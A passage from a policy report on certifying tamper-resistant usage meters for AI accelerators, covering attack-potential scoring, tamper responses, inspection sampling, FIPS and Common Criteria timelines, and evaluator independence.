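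Building on PP-0117 might also save work later. *Secure Sub-System in System on Chip (SoC) Protection Profile* (Menda-Shabat, 2023) describes how one evaluation can serve several chips. As in composite evaluation, the first laboratory writes a report for later ones. This report explains what the protected block needs from the chip around it. According to Eurosmart, the evaluation can be reused if the interfaces stay the same and the manufacturer uses the same process at the same sites. A new accelerator generation often moves to a new process, so the saving might last for only one or two products.

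### Who writes a profile, and how long it takes

International technical communities such as DSC-iTC write the kind of profile that governments recognise worldwide. DSC-iTC's contributors were Google, Samsung, two testing laboratories and the American and British schemes. Eurosmart, a trade association, used a similar group for PP-0117, which included laboratories, certification bodies and chip companies such as Infineon, Qualcomm and Xilinx (now part of AMD).

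Regulators should take part from the first draft, whichever body ends up owning the profile, because vendors would be helping to set their own requirements. The most important decisions for the usage meter concern the boundary, the accuracy of the count and the treatment of the owner as an attacker.

A laboratory then evaluates the profile. According to BSI (2023), the laboratory assessed PP-0117's introduction, conformance claims, security problem definition, objectives, newly defined requirements and requirements as a whole. This process can catch a threat that no requirement addresses. It is less likely to catch a bad assumption, because the rest of the profile can be consistent with that assumption. For example, DSC-iTC's profile is internally consistent, even though it would be useless against an accelerator's owner.

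Eurosmart's *Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip (3S in SoC) Protection Profile* (2022), the first certified edition, dates its first draft to 27 May 2021. Eurosmart revised the draft in September and November in response to the laboratory's findings, and Menda-Shabat gives the certification date as 1 March 2022, about nine months after the first draft. An update that added two packages and changed to CC:2022 was certified in December 2023. BSI set that certificate to expire after ten years but notes that technical standards are typically reviewed every five.

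The meter's profile would probably take longer. Eurosmart had PP-0084 to build on and laboratories that already knew how to attack security chips, while nobody has yet tested a requirement like FAU_MTR_EXT.1 on a real accelerator. Before the profile was finished, a vendor with a prototype could put the draft requirements in its own security target. A trial evaluation would show whether laboratories could measure the count accurately enough, and the profile's authors could correct the percentages before making them binding on everyone.

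## Testing tamper resistance when the chip's owner is the attacker

A laboratory could not credibly certify that a usage meter would withstand a government that owns thousands of the chips. It could certify narrower claims, such as how much work a skilled team needed to defeat the meter on one chip, whether that work also defeated the meters on other chips, and how often an inspector noticed the damage. These claims may be enough for a meter that only reports usage, but they are not enough for one that has to stop a government from using its own chips.

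Petrie and Aarne reviewed the public evidence on secure enclosures in 2025. Only four devices on sale then had reached FIPS Level 4, and nobody had publicly broken any of them, although somebody had broken an older IBM model. They concluded that states could probably defeat even the best enclosures, but they found it hard to estimate the cost per device, which is the most important number for a regulator.

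### What a "High" rating leaves open

The top rating in ENISA's smart-card method, High, covers every score of 31 points or more, so a product gets the same rating whether its easiest attack would require the resources of a well-equipped company or a national laboratory. ENISA's method for devices with security boxes also has no upper limit on its top rating, which starts at 35 points.

The general Common Criteria method calls attacks past the top of its attack-potential scale "Beyond High". A product can be vulnerable to them and still pass AVA_VAN.5. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that runs the country's certification scheme, notes that evaluators typically will not recognise weaknesses that require a very high attack potential to exploit.

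A state could also put far more work into the search than the three person-months that ENISA allows for attack testing on a new chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a state might assign hundreds of people to a secret effort and thousands of experts to an open one. A thousand people working for a year would put in 4,000 times as much effort as the laboratory. A laboratory that finds nothing has no partial result from which to estimate how long a full attack would take.

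In the security-box method, the longest time category is "more than one month", so an attack that takes five weeks gets the same points for time as one that takes five years.

The points for samples are even less suitable for accelerators, because an attacker who owns 10,000 of them would lose little by using up eleven instead of one. Suppose an expert needs over a month and specialised equipment to find an attack, which a proficient technician can then repeat within a day. The security-box method gives this attack a total of 25 points (Moderate) if the expert uses up one fully working device, and 41 points (High) if the expert uses up eleven.

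The smart-card method's cut-off of 2,000 samples for a practical attack is also too low. At $30,000 each, 2,000 accelerators cost $60 million. A state with 100,000 accelerators could destroy that many and still have 98 per cent left. A certifier for AI chips should therefore not rate an attack as harder because of the number of samples it needs, unless losing that many would be serious for the largest owner.

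These scales are already spreading to server hardware. The *Threat Model* for OpenPRoT, an open-source root-of-trust firmware project, bases its description of attackers on the smart-card method. A meter's designers might well do the same, but they would need to change the points for time and samples before using the scales to make claims about resistance to attacks by states.

### Defeating one chip or all of them

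How much an attack must cost to deter an attacker depends on what the attacker gains. Visa's old rules for PIN pads required an attack to cost at least $25,000 per device. That would also deter most commercial owners of a $30,000 accelerator, since they could buy another chip for little more. A government that can't buy chips because of export controls might pay several times the list price to disable the meter on one.

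Whether the attacker has to start again on every chip matters even more. Suppose three specialists in different fields spend three months finding an attack, at a total cost of about $3.1 million: $200,000 in salaries, $2 million for an ion-beam instrument, and $870,000 for the 29 accelerators they destroy. An expert with the same kind of instrument can then repeat the attack in just under a week per chip. If the attack also uses some restricted design information, it would score 34 on the smart-card scale, so the meter could earn a High rating.

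| | Every chip needs laboratory work | The work reveals a flaw that software can exploit on every chip |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of finding the attack | $3.1 million | $3.1 million |
| Work to free 10,000 chips | 10,000 instrument-weeks | Running a program on each server |
| Time needed | 19 years with ten instruments, or about a year with 200 | Perhaps a day |
| Main further cost | $400 million for 200 instruments | Almost nothing |
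| Smart-card score | 34 (High) | About 22 (Enhanced-Basic) |

The 10,000 chips cost $300 million, so unlocking them one at a time would cost more than they are worth, or take longer than their useful life. Exploiting a flaw they share would cost about 1 per cent of their price. The two attacks' scores differ by 12 points, but a regulator would learn more from the time and money each attack requires.

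Some attacks fall in between. ENISA's catalogue of smart-card attacks includes lowering the supply voltage while a counter is going up. The memory may then store the new value so weakly that an attacker can roll the count back. The attacker has to do this to each chip, but ENISA classes the equipment as standard, and an owner who had worked out the timing might build the attack into the servers' power supplies. Ansari's argument that physical attacks do not scale is much less convincing for attacks like this than for ion-beam attacks.

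Spreading licence-checking blocks over the chip, as in Petrie's design, does not solve the problem either, because a logical mistake in one block would be in all of them. Ansari also doubts that a block of about 40,000 transistors has room for good protection against side channels and voltage glitches.

An evaluator should spend most of the time on what the chips have in common, such as firmware, licence checks, test modes and any shared keys. The certificate should state whether the laboratory knows of any attack that works on every chip, even if finding it was extremely expensive. For attacks on single chips, it should give the time per chip, the cost of the equipment and the share of chips that still work afterwards.

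### What today's accelerators protect against

Nvidia's H100 already has signed firmware, a hardware root of trust, and confidential computing, which isolates and encrypts a customer's work so that the cloud company running the server cannot read it. These features protect customers from the cloud company and from one another, but according to a RAND report that Ansari quotes, they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

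Ansari adds that confidential computing generally treats sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. Researchers with physical access have defeated some confidential computing features. A vendor could still use these features in a meter, but a regulator should not take their presence as evidence that the owner cannot tamper with the meter.

O'Gara and colleagues recommend retesting existing security components before using them for governance, because their designers had other attackers in mind and a successful attack could now do more harm. They suggest that researchers without the chip designers' cooperation could start with reprogrammable chips. These chips would help researchers test a meter's logic, but not the enclosure of a real accelerator.

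### Reporting needs less protection than enforcing

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo, asked for a device that nobody could bypass without making it permanently inoperable, even with highly sophisticated tampering. Petrie and Aarne later set a more modest goal of making circumvention cost more than it is worth for most actors in most circumstances. They also distinguish between owners who cheat secretly and owners who break the rules openly.

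An owner who cheats in secret wants everyone to believe the meter's reports. Tamper evidence can be enough against this owner if inspectors visit and discovery has consequences. Secrecy also limits how many people can take part. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which involved dozens of employees, as one of the larger known corporate deceptions of this type. They think a state could involve hundreds.

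Suppose instead that a government agrees to run its accelerators only under licence, then openly abandons the agreement. It does not care if inspectors find broken seals. Other governments would learn nothing new from tamper evidence, and the chips would keep working. To prevent their continued use, the device has to disable the accelerator before anyone can disable the meter.

Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to disable a chip. Capacitors could send a destructive surge through it. Antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, could scramble circuits across it. A layer of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, could physically destroy it. Only the antifuses require changes to the accelerator chip itself.

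The attacker would try to disable the sensors before they trigger a tamper response. ENISA's list of attacks on security boxes includes pushing a needle between the tracks of a mesh, short-circuiting the mesh's connector, cutting the battery wire, and hitting the tamper circuit with an electromagnetic pulse. The 2024 memo suggests a circuit that needs power to keep the nanothermite from igniting, so that cutting the battery wire would set it off, but a flat battery would also set it off.

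A tamper response can be useful without working every time. If it destroyed nine in every ten chips attacked, a state that attacked 10,000 would end up with 1,000 usable chips. A laboratory could estimate this rate by attacking 30 samples, at a cost of $900,000 in accelerators. If every attack failed, the laboratory could be 95 per cent confident that its success rate was below about 10 per cent. However, that figure would apply only to the laboratory's team and methods, and a state could improve with practice.

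Enforcement can also be worthwhile if it only delays a state. If licences expire after 30 days and a state needs another year to bypass the restrictions on its chips, other governments have that year to respond. A laboratory cannot guarantee a delay of that length, but its figures for the time needed per chip would help governments judge whether one is likely.

### How many chips to inspect

For a meter that only reports, the regulator can calculate how many inspections it needs. Let *f* be the share of chips that the owner has altered and *d* the chance that an inspector spots an altered chip. A randomly chosen chip exposes the cheating with probability *fd*, so the chance that *n* inspections expose it at least once is:

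1 − (1 − *fd*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Share of chips altered (*f*) | Chance of spotting an altered chip (*d*) | Chance that 300 inspections catch at least one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 1% | 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 14% | 5,990 |

The number of inspections needed hardly depends on the size of the fleet, so inspecting a very large owner costs relatively little. Small-scale cheating is hard to catch, but less useful to the owner. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 accelerators in 56 days, according to Petrie and Aarne. An owner of 100,000 would have to alter about 2 per cent of them to hide a run of that size. Even if inspectors spotted only half of the altered chips they examined, 300 inspections would give them a 95 per cent chance of catching at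 least one.

The formula assumes that inspectors choose the chips and that the owner cannot withhold any. Petrie and Aarne warn that a cheating owner might report altered chips as lost. Genuine hardware failures would make that excuse plausible, so owners should have to hand over the remains of every failed chip, and inspectors should treat any missing chip as suspicious.

It also assumes that each inspection is an independent chance to detect an alteration. If *d* is 50 per cent because half of all alterations leave visible scratches, more inspections will help. But if it is 50 per cent because nobody knows whether the state has a way to reseal the enclosure perfectly, more inspections cannot raise the chance of detection above 50 per cent. In that case inspectors need a different kind of test, such as X-raying some enclosures or cutting them open.

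A laboratory can measure *d* with a blind trial in which one team opens and reseals some enclosures and inspectors try to pick them out from untouched ones. If the team alters 29 enclosures and the inspectors find them all, the laboratory can be 95 per cent confident that they would spot at least 90 per cent of that team's alterations. A state's team might be better at hiding its work. Petrie and Aarne mention that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, and they recommend combining several kinds of tamper evidence with the video cameras that data centres already have.

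The trial should also measure false accusations. If inspectors wrongly flagged one untouched chip in 1,000, then 300 inspections of an honest owner would have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one false accusation. The regulator would need a second, more reliable test before imposing a penalty or announcing that a government had cheated.

### Where to put the enclosure

Designers could put an enclosure around the chip, the circuit board or the whole server. A larger enclosure is generally quicker to design because it does not have to fit a particular accelerator as closely, but it has more surface to protect and contains more parts that can fail.

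| Enclosure | Heat | Power for the sensors | Repair | Effect of a destructive false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | A barrier between the chip and its cooler must be very thin and conduct heat well | Little room for a battery inside | Technicians can still reach everything except the chip | Loses one accelerator |
| Circuit board | Air, liquid or heat must cross the barrier | A small battery could fit inside | A cheap failed part may mean discarding the whole board | Loses the one or two accelerators on the board |
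| Server | Fans or coolant pipes need larger openings | Plenty of room for a battery | Technicians cannot reach fans, network cards or other parts inside | Loses several accelerators, such as the four in one tray of Nvidia's NVL72 rack |

Any enclosure has to let out the accelerator's heat, which can reach 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal foam, which blocks any straight path for a probe, and using radio waves to detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside, so no coolant would have to cross the boundary. Evaluators would have to test these designs at full power, because an enclosure that is secure when cool may behave differently in a hot server.

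The sensors need power even when the accelerator is in a crate. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using batteries or supplying power throughout shipping, as shippers do for refrigerated goods. Another option is an enclosure that acts as a physically unclonable function, or PUF. The device measures tiny manufacturing variations in a mesh around it and calculates a key from them. Drilling changes the mesh, so the device can no longer produce the key. This works without a battery, but calculating the key can take seconds, so the device still needs faster sensors while it is running.

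A PUF can disable an accelerator only if the key unlocks something the accelerator needs, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that if every chip uses the same firmware, one leaked copy could unlock them all. A rogue employee at the manufacturer could therefore defeat an enclosure that had passed every physical test.

Repairs become a bigger problem as the enclosure grows. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected ones. If 5 per cent of accelerators failed each year, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 19 per cent for a sealed tray of four and 98 per cent for a sealed rack of 72. The rack would need spare accelerators inside. Petrie and Aarne think this would be easier in Nvidia's rack, where the accelerators connect through central switches, than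 in Google's grid layout, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

If each enclosure gave one false alarm per century, an owner of 10,000 accelerators would lose about 100 a year on average, whether the enclosures held one chip or 72. At $30,000 per chip, that is $3 million a year, or 1 per cent of the hardware's price, and the owner might demand compensation from whoever had required the enclosures. With the larger enclosures, the owner would lose a whole rack at a time, and false alarms might be more frequent because larger enclosures need more sensors.

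These drawbacks favour a chip-level enclosure when the mechanism is used for enforcement, because a false alarm would then destroy the hardware. A server-level enclosure is more practical for a reporting meter, because a false alarm need only lead to an inspector's visit. Technicians could also open the server for repairs if an inspector watched and resealed it.

### When AI does the expert's work

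AI systems that are good at finding flaws reduce the time and expertise an attack requires. ENISA already notes in its security-box method that attackers need less skill once someone has distributed an effective tool. An AI system can be such a tool for many products at once.

The hypothetical key extraction against the usage meter scored 26 points, enough for the meter to pass AVA_VAN.4. If an AI system let a proficient attacker find the attack in under a week, instead of an expert in over a month, the points for time and expertise would each fall from 5 to 2. The total would then be 20, and the unchanged meter would pass only AVA_VAN.2.

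The rules for counting time also need revision. The security-box method counts unattended work at a third of its elapsed time, so 24 hours of computing counts as one eight-hour working day. If a thousand AI agents searched the meter's firmware in parallel for a day, an evaluator following this rule could record one day's work. A certifier might do better to score the cost of the computation.

AI helps less with physical work. It can analyse power measurements or plan where to cut, but the attacker still needs the ion beam, the samples and somebody to prepare them. AI is likely to help most with finding flaws in firmware and licence checks, which are also the flaws most likely to be exploitable on every chip. Publishing the design, as Petrie and colleagues propose, would give attackers' AI systems more to study, but would also let independent researchers search it for flaws.

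Laboratories can use the same systems, and they have confidential design files and special test samples that an attacker may lack. A certifier could require an AI search of the meter's entire code and circuit design before issuing a certificate, and another search whenever a much more capable model appeared. The certificate would need to name the model and the amount of computation used, because a search that found nothing with last year's model would be weak evidence of what an attacker could find with this year's.

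## Fitting evaluation cost and time to yearly chip releases

Nvidia now releases a new AI accelerator about once a year, and each is likely to be useful for only about three years. If an evaluation takes two and a half years, it has to start long before the chip goes on sale, or the certificate will arrive when most of the chips are nearly obsolete. Nvidia's H100 took about that long to get a FIPS 140-3 certificate, and its testing began after the chip had reached customers.

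### Delay costs more than testing

Vendors negotiate fees privately with laboratories, and most published estimates come from laboratories and consultants that sell the work. A rough calculation still shows that the fees are small relative to the value of the chips. ENISA allows about three person-months to attack a new chip at AVA_VAN.5. If a laboratory charged $30,000 per person-month, the attack testing would cost $90,000, or 90 cents per chip on a run of 100,000 accelerators. Ten times as much testing would cost $9 per chip.

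Suppose a vendor makes 100,000 accelerators worth $30,000 each, and the whole evaluation costs $5 million, including the destroyed samples and the vendor's own paperwork. The evaluation then adds $50 to the cost of each accelerator. Together the accelerators are worth $3 billion, so at an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, a three-month delay in selling them would cost $75 million. Finishing one week sooner would save more than the evaluation costs. A vendor therefore has good reason to pay for extra evaluators to speed up the work, and a regulator need not settle for light testing to keep the price down.

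Higher Common Criteria levels cost more partly because the vendor has to produce more evidence. A company designing a new meter can plan for that evidence cheaply at the start, but producing it after the chip is finished would be very expensive.

Nvidia has already completed an EAL4 evaluation of software that runs in cars. The sec-certs entry *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* records a Dutch certificate from February 2026. The project number suggests that the Dutch scheme registered the application in early 2025.

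| Evaluation | Time |
|---|---|
| Common Criteria EAL4+, Nvidia's car software | Probably about a year |
| Attack testing at AVA_VAN.5, new chip | About three person-months, within a longer evaluation |
| Attack testing at AVA_VAN.5, product built on a certified chip | One to three person-months |
| FIPS 140-3 Level 2, Nvidia H100 | About 29 months from its listing as under test |
| FIPS 140-3, government review only | About three months on average at the pace of mid-2026 |
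| PCI approval of a payment terminal | 14 days for PCI SSC's first response, once the laboratory has finished |

### How long the H100 took

Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2025), the chip joined NIST's list of modules in laboratory testing on 22 February 2024 and was still there in mid-October 2025. NIST's rule that entries leave this list after 18 months is evidently not strict, since the list published on 28 November 2026 still contained modules from March 2024.

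The *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) from sec-certs shows that government reviewers were reading the H100 submission by 24 July 2026. A day later, sec-certs recorded that the reviewers were considering the laboratory's answers to their comments. The certificate must have followed within days. Corsec, the consultancy that worked with Nvidia on the validation, gives the certificate number as 5446 and the level as 2 in its announcement, *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*.

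The H100's certificate probably dates from 28 or 29 July, judging by neighbouring certificates. *Cryptographic Testing*, the laboratory atsec's list of its own work, dates certificate 5445 to 28 July. Thales TCT (2026) announced a validation on 29 July, and ExecutiveBiz gives that certificate's number as 5450. The date is not certain, because NIST (2026) lists some March certificates out of date order.

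The process took about 29 months. If the testing list was up to date, government review took at most nine and a half of those months. At least two-thirds of the time would then have gone to the laboratory's work and to Nvidia's documents and corrections. A faster government queue would not have shortened that part.

Meanwhile, Nvidia released the H200, an improved version of the same design, and then the B200 and B300 from the next generation, Blackwell. Nvidia's driver notes, *Version 580.95.05(Linux)/581.42(Windows)*, already cover both Blackwell products. The following generation, Rubin, was due in the second half of 2026. The B200 also offers confidential computing, but an H100 certificate does not cover it. In late November, neither of NIST's lists showed any Nvidia product, although nine entries across the two lists were hidden.

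A regulator could use the H100's certificate as evidence that the chip's approved algorithms work correctly and that it handles keys as the standard requires. Level 2 requires that tampering leave evidence, but it doesn't require the module to respond to tampering or pass a side-channel test. The certificate is not evidence that the H100's performance counters are accurate, and an owner with a laboratory might be able to extract its keys. The module has the same name as the whole GPU, so readers have to check the security policy for the exact boundary, the firmware version and the level reached in each area. If the certificate has the usual five-year term, it will stay active until 2031, nine years after the chip's launch.

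### Nvidia's smaller second submission

Nvidia submitted only one part of Vera, the processor it pairs with its Rubin accelerators. That part is called the Vera PSC Cryptographic Module. PSC presumably stands for "platform security controller", Nvidia's name in other products for the block that manages keys and secure start-up.

sec-certs found the module on the government's list on 21 August 2026, while NIST was collecting its fee. It waited 22 days for a reviewer, entered review on 16 September and was still there on 6 November. By 24 November it had gone from the public list. NIST may have validated it, Nvidia may have withdrawn it, or it may be one of the eight entries that NIST counted but did not display. Its absence alone is not proof of a certificate, and only an entry in NIST's database of validated modules would settle the matter.

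If NIST did validate it, government review took about three months at most. Either way, Nvidia finished laboratory testing in the year it planned to release the product, whereas it did not begin testing the H100 until about two years after announcing it. A meter's designer should copy this approach if the small block contains everything the certificate needs to cover.

### What happened to the two-year queue

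The two-year estimate that vendors have often heard for the FIPS queue was reasonable in 2025 but is now out of date. The number of modules under government review fell from 308 on 16 June 2026 to 201 on 6 September, according to sec-certs snapshots, and was 182 on 24 November.

Certificate numbers show why. NIST (2025) had reached 5098 by the end of November 2025, and the rate rose steeply after that.

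| Period | Change in certificate number | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August to 30 November 2025 | 5051 to 5098 | 12 |
| 30 November 2025 to 11 March 2026 | 5098 to 5184 | 26 |
| 11 March to 28 July 2026 | 5184 to 5445 | 57 |

A queue of 308 modules would take about 25 months to clear at 12 certificates a month, while a queue of 182 takes just over three months at 57 a month. The first period includes the US government shutdown of October and November 2025, which somewhat exaggerates the improvement, but the improvement is too large for the shutdown to be the only cause.

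Individual modules show the same change. A security module for Amazon's servers joined the list in May 2025 and spent about 329 of its 377 days waiting for a reviewer, according to sec-certs. The review itself took seven weeks. An Intel networking module had waited 250 days, sec-certs found. The Vera module waited less than four weeks.

Some vendors still wait much longer. sec-certs tracked one SUSE software module on the list for 1,093 days. In the November list, 12 modules were waiting for a reviewer. Eight had waited less than a month, but the other four, all SK hynix drives, had been waiting since 2025. About 65 modules were waiting for their laboratories to answer comments or resubmit. A vendor with good documents and a responsive laboratory can now avoid much of the delay.

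The faster pace may mean less scrutiny. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* reports that the government planned to adopt a "trust but verify" approach to the laboratories' submissions. If reviewers now check less, the programme relies more on laboratories that vendors choose and pay. A regulator who wanted quick decisions about usage meters would do better to hire more reviewers than to have each one check less.

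### Certifying less, or certifying it earlier

Reusing a small block is probably the best way to save time. AMD puts a similar security processor into many of its chips, and atsec's list shows a separate FIPS certificate for each family. The security processor in AMD's Genoa server chips, which went on sale in November 2022, received its certificate 26 months later. For the next main generation, Turin, the certificate came 12 months after launch. The shrinking backlog may explain part of the difference, but the laboratory and AMD also had more practice. Both certificates are only at Level 1, so a usage meter would need much more testing.

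A smaller accelerator company could buy a security block instead of designing one. Rambus sells ready-made roots of trust for other companies to build into their chips, and several of these products have Level 2 certificates. Their physical protection still depends on the finished chip. Composite evaluation lets a laboratory reuse results for such a block, but moving to a new manufacturing process can eliminate the savings.

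BSI has a maintenance procedure for products that change only slightly, and NIST accepts reduced submissions for some changes, such as correcting a published vulnerability or moving an already tested block into a new chip. A meter's certifier could similarly shorten the evaluation of a new accelerator whose meter had not changed. The laboratory would examine only the meter's new link to the compute units and repeat the accuracy tests.

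Provisional certificates let a product go on sale before the full review ends. NIST meant its interim validations to do this, but Corsec, which advises vendors, warned that agencies might refuse them. In May 2024 NIST dropped the idea of requiring any vendor to take one. Buyers had little reason to accept an interim certificate when they could choose another product with a full one.

Provisional approval would suit the usage meter better, because the regulator could attach conditions. The regulator might issue 30-day licences for a provisionally certified chip and longer ones after the full review, and could stop renewing them if the chip failed. This works only if any flaw the review finds does not let owners bypass licensing, so the laboratory should finish attacking the licence checks before any chips ship. Provisional approval would be riskier for a meter that only reported usage, because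 the regulator would have no licences to withhold.

Automation can shorten the routine parts of an evaluation, though somebody would still have to open the chip and attack it. Laboratories already use a NIST system to run algorithm tests, and NIST has a project to let them submit other evidence in a form that computers can check. Automation would help most with FIPS, which is largely a list of specific requirements. The usage meter's accuracy tests, which involve thousands of programs and power cuts, could also run automatically.

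The Open Compute Project, in which companies share designs for data-centre hardware, has a faster model for firmware. Under its S.A.F.E. programme, an approved security company reviews a vendor's firmware and publishes a short signed report that lists the remaining problems and includes a hash of the code. A customer can check that hash against the hash of the firmware on a delivered device. The programme is designed for repeated reviews of new versions, so it suits a product that changes every few months. However, it does not test the hardware against attacks at the AVA_VAN.5 level, and the vendor pays the reviewer. For a usage meter, these reviews could supplement a certificate between full evaluations but could not replace it.

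### Patching a certified meter

Installing a security update can take a device outside its certificate. Petrie and colleagues suggest an update every three months for their guarantee processor. If the meter needed updates that often and a certifier took three months to approve each one, owners would always run firmware one update behind. If approval took 29 months, as with the H100, they would be nine or ten updates behind.

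Ordinary customers want a security flaw fixed as soon as possible, but the owner of a metered accelerator may prefer to keep the old firmware because the flaw lets them run unlicensed work. The regulator would therefore need to set a deadline for each important update and refuse new licences to chips that still reported the old firmware's hash.

The approval rules could depend on what the vendor was changing.

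| Change | Example | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the certified boundary | A new driver for the accelerator | No approval needed if the interface to the meter stays the same |
| Inside the boundary, but not related to security | A clearer error message | The laboratory confirms within a few days that nothing else has changed |
| Urgent security fix | A correction to the licence check | The regulator accepts it at once for 90 days while the laboratory examines it |
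| Change to how the meter counts | Support for a new low-power mode | Nobody may use it until the laboratory has repeated the accuracy tests |

A vendor could abuse the urgent route by describing any update as a security fix, or by hiding an unwanted function in a real one. The laboratory should at least compare the old and new code before the regulator accepts an urgent update. This comparison is faster if the meter's firmware is small and separate from the rest of the accelerator's software.

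Machine-checked proofs could make such reviews much faster. Producing them used to be extremely slow, and verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. But in October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. A computer can check every step of these proofs, so an evaluator does not have to trust the AI that wrote them.

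A vendor could use an AI system to prove that the meter's firmware never lowers the count and never accepts the same licence twice. A proof can cover every sequence of commands, while laboratory tests can cover only a sample. After an update, the AI could repair the proof and the laboratory could rerun the proof checker, perhaps on the same day. Common Criteria already requires mathematical models at its highest levels, so the idea would not be new to evaluators.

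The evaluators would have to check that the proof covered the right thing. A proof that the firmware adds up every pulse it receives is no use if the owner has blocked half the pulses. Some of Anthropic's proofs apply only to inputs up to a certain size. Proofs about software also assume that the processor follows its instructions, and an owner can make that assumption false by disturbing the voltage at the right moment. Evaluators should use the time they save on reading code to test physical attacks.

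### If the signing algorithm has to change

Replacing a cryptographic algorithm is harder than an ordinary update. The usage meter relies on signatures to authenticate its reports, licences and firmware. If somebody found a way to forge those signatures, an owner could produce false reports, issue their own licences and install firmware that didn't count usage.

An update might not solve the problem, because the meter checks an update's signature before accepting it. If the old algorithm is already broken, a forged update could pass the same check as the regulator's emergency update. The code that makes this check may also be in permanent memory that nobody can alter. Renewing the chips' own identities would also be difficult, because each meter could generate a new key but would have to use its old key to prove that the new one was genuine.

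The designer can avoid most of this by including a second algorithm, based on different mathematics, from the start. The factory would register two public keys for each meter, and the permanent start-up code would require both signatures on every firmware update, so an attacker who could forge one would still need to forge the other. The extra overhead is moderate. A signature under ML-DSA, a new algorithm designed to resist quantum computers, is at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common type of ECDSA signature.

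Certified hardware with the newer algorithms already exists. The Thales module validated in July 2026 supports ML-DSA and the Leighton-Micali scheme, which is well suited to signing firmware. ExecutiveBiz reports that, according to Thales, the module was the first HSM whose FIPS 140-3 validation included the full set of post-quantum algorithms chosen by the US National Security Agency.

A sudden change would also overwhelm the certifiers. When NIST withdraws approval from an algorithm, all the vendors that rely on it need new certificates at about the same time. If 1,000 modules needed revalidation, reviewers working at the mid-2026 pace would take about 18 months, even if they did nothing else. A regulator should therefore have the laboratory test both of the meter's algorithms during the original evaluation. Switching off the weaker one would then be a settings change that the certificate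 already allowed.

### A schedule for a yearly chip

The certifier would have to examine the meter first and the accelerator later. In the schedule below, the designer sends the finished accelerator design to the factory a year before the chip goes on sale and receives the first samples four months later.

| Months before sale | Chip designer | Laboratory and certifier |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Fixes the design of the meter block and its interface | The laboratory starts evaluating the block on a test chip |
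| 14 | Finishes the link between the meter and the compute units | The laboratory traces the link in the design data and reports mistakes |
| 12 | Sends the accelerator to the factory | The certifier approves the meter block |
| 8 | Receives the first samples | The laboratory tests the count and attacks the meter and its link |
| 4 | Freezes the firmware for the launch | The laboratory finishes its report |
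| 3 | Begins volume production | The certifier reviews the report |
| 0 | Starts selling the chip | The certifier issues a full certificate, or a provisional one for up to six months |

The design check at 14 months is the most valuable step, because correcting a circuit is still fairly cheap then. The schedule allows four months for testing samples, enough for three months of attacks and some repeat tests. It also assumes that review takes about three months, which FIPS achieved in mid-2026 but not a year earlier. A certificate can come before a release, as Thales showed when it announced a validation in July for a version due out in August, although that version belonged to an existing product line.

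With a new accelerator every year, the laboratory would be working on two generations at once. About three older generations would still be in service, and their meters would need retesting against new attacks, so the certifier would have to plan for about five generations in total. If the designer kept the same meter block for two or three generations, the laboratory could use the time saved to examine the links.

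The plan leaves little time to fix a serious hardware flaw. If the laboratory found one six months before the launch, the designer would have to correct the circuit, wait about four months for new chips and have them tested again, which would delay the launch by several months. The vendor would press for a provisional certificate instead. The regulator should decide which flaws rule out a provisional certificate before billions of dollars of chips are waiting in a warehouse. An attack that took a week of laboratory work on each chip might be tolerable for one generation if licences were short-term and inspections frequent, but a flaw that let software disable every meter should stop the sale.

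## Choosing evaluators that rival companies and states can accept

An evaluation of a usage meter might have to satisfy an accelerator company, its competitors and two hostile governments, each with different reasons to doubt it. A regulator may suspect the laboratory of leniency towards the vendor that pays it. The vendor may fear that the laboratory will leak its designs to a competitor. A foreign government may believe that the laboratory, or the certification body above it, works for the other side. Removing one doubt can worsen another. For instance, letting a second country's laboratory examine the meter would reassure that country but make a leak more likely.

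### A laboratory that the vendor pays

An early text of the Common Criteria recognition arrangement defined an evaluation laboratory as one that works independently of a product's developers, "usually on a commercial basis" (Common Criteria, 2000). Accreditation bodies check that the laboratory has competent staff, suitable equipment and rules against conflicts of interest, and the certification body reviews its reports. Neither check changes who picks the laboratory, and certified products have had flaws that a more demanding laboratory might have found.

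An experiment in India suggests that changing who picks and pays evaluators can make their reports more accurate. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and recheck a sample of their readings. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limit, and that the factories polluted less.

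A chip regulator could likewise charge every vendor a fee and use the money to pay laboratories that it chose. Rechecking the laboratories' work would be harder, though. A second inspector can measure the same chimney, but a laboratory that finds no flaw in a meter may not have looked hard enough. To test this, the certifier could insert ten mistakes into a copy of the firmware and count how many the laboratory found. A laboratory that read only half the code would have about one chance in a thousand of finding all ten.

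The main drawback of random assignment is delay, because a new laboratory has to learn the design. If that took an extra month and delayed the launch of 100,000 accelerators, the vendor would lose about $25 million at the interest rate used earlier. The regulator could limit the delay by keeping the same laboratory for one generation of the meter and switching laboratories for the next. The pool of laboratories may also be small, since attacking the newest chips takes rare skills and equipment.

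### A laboratory that knows competitors' designs

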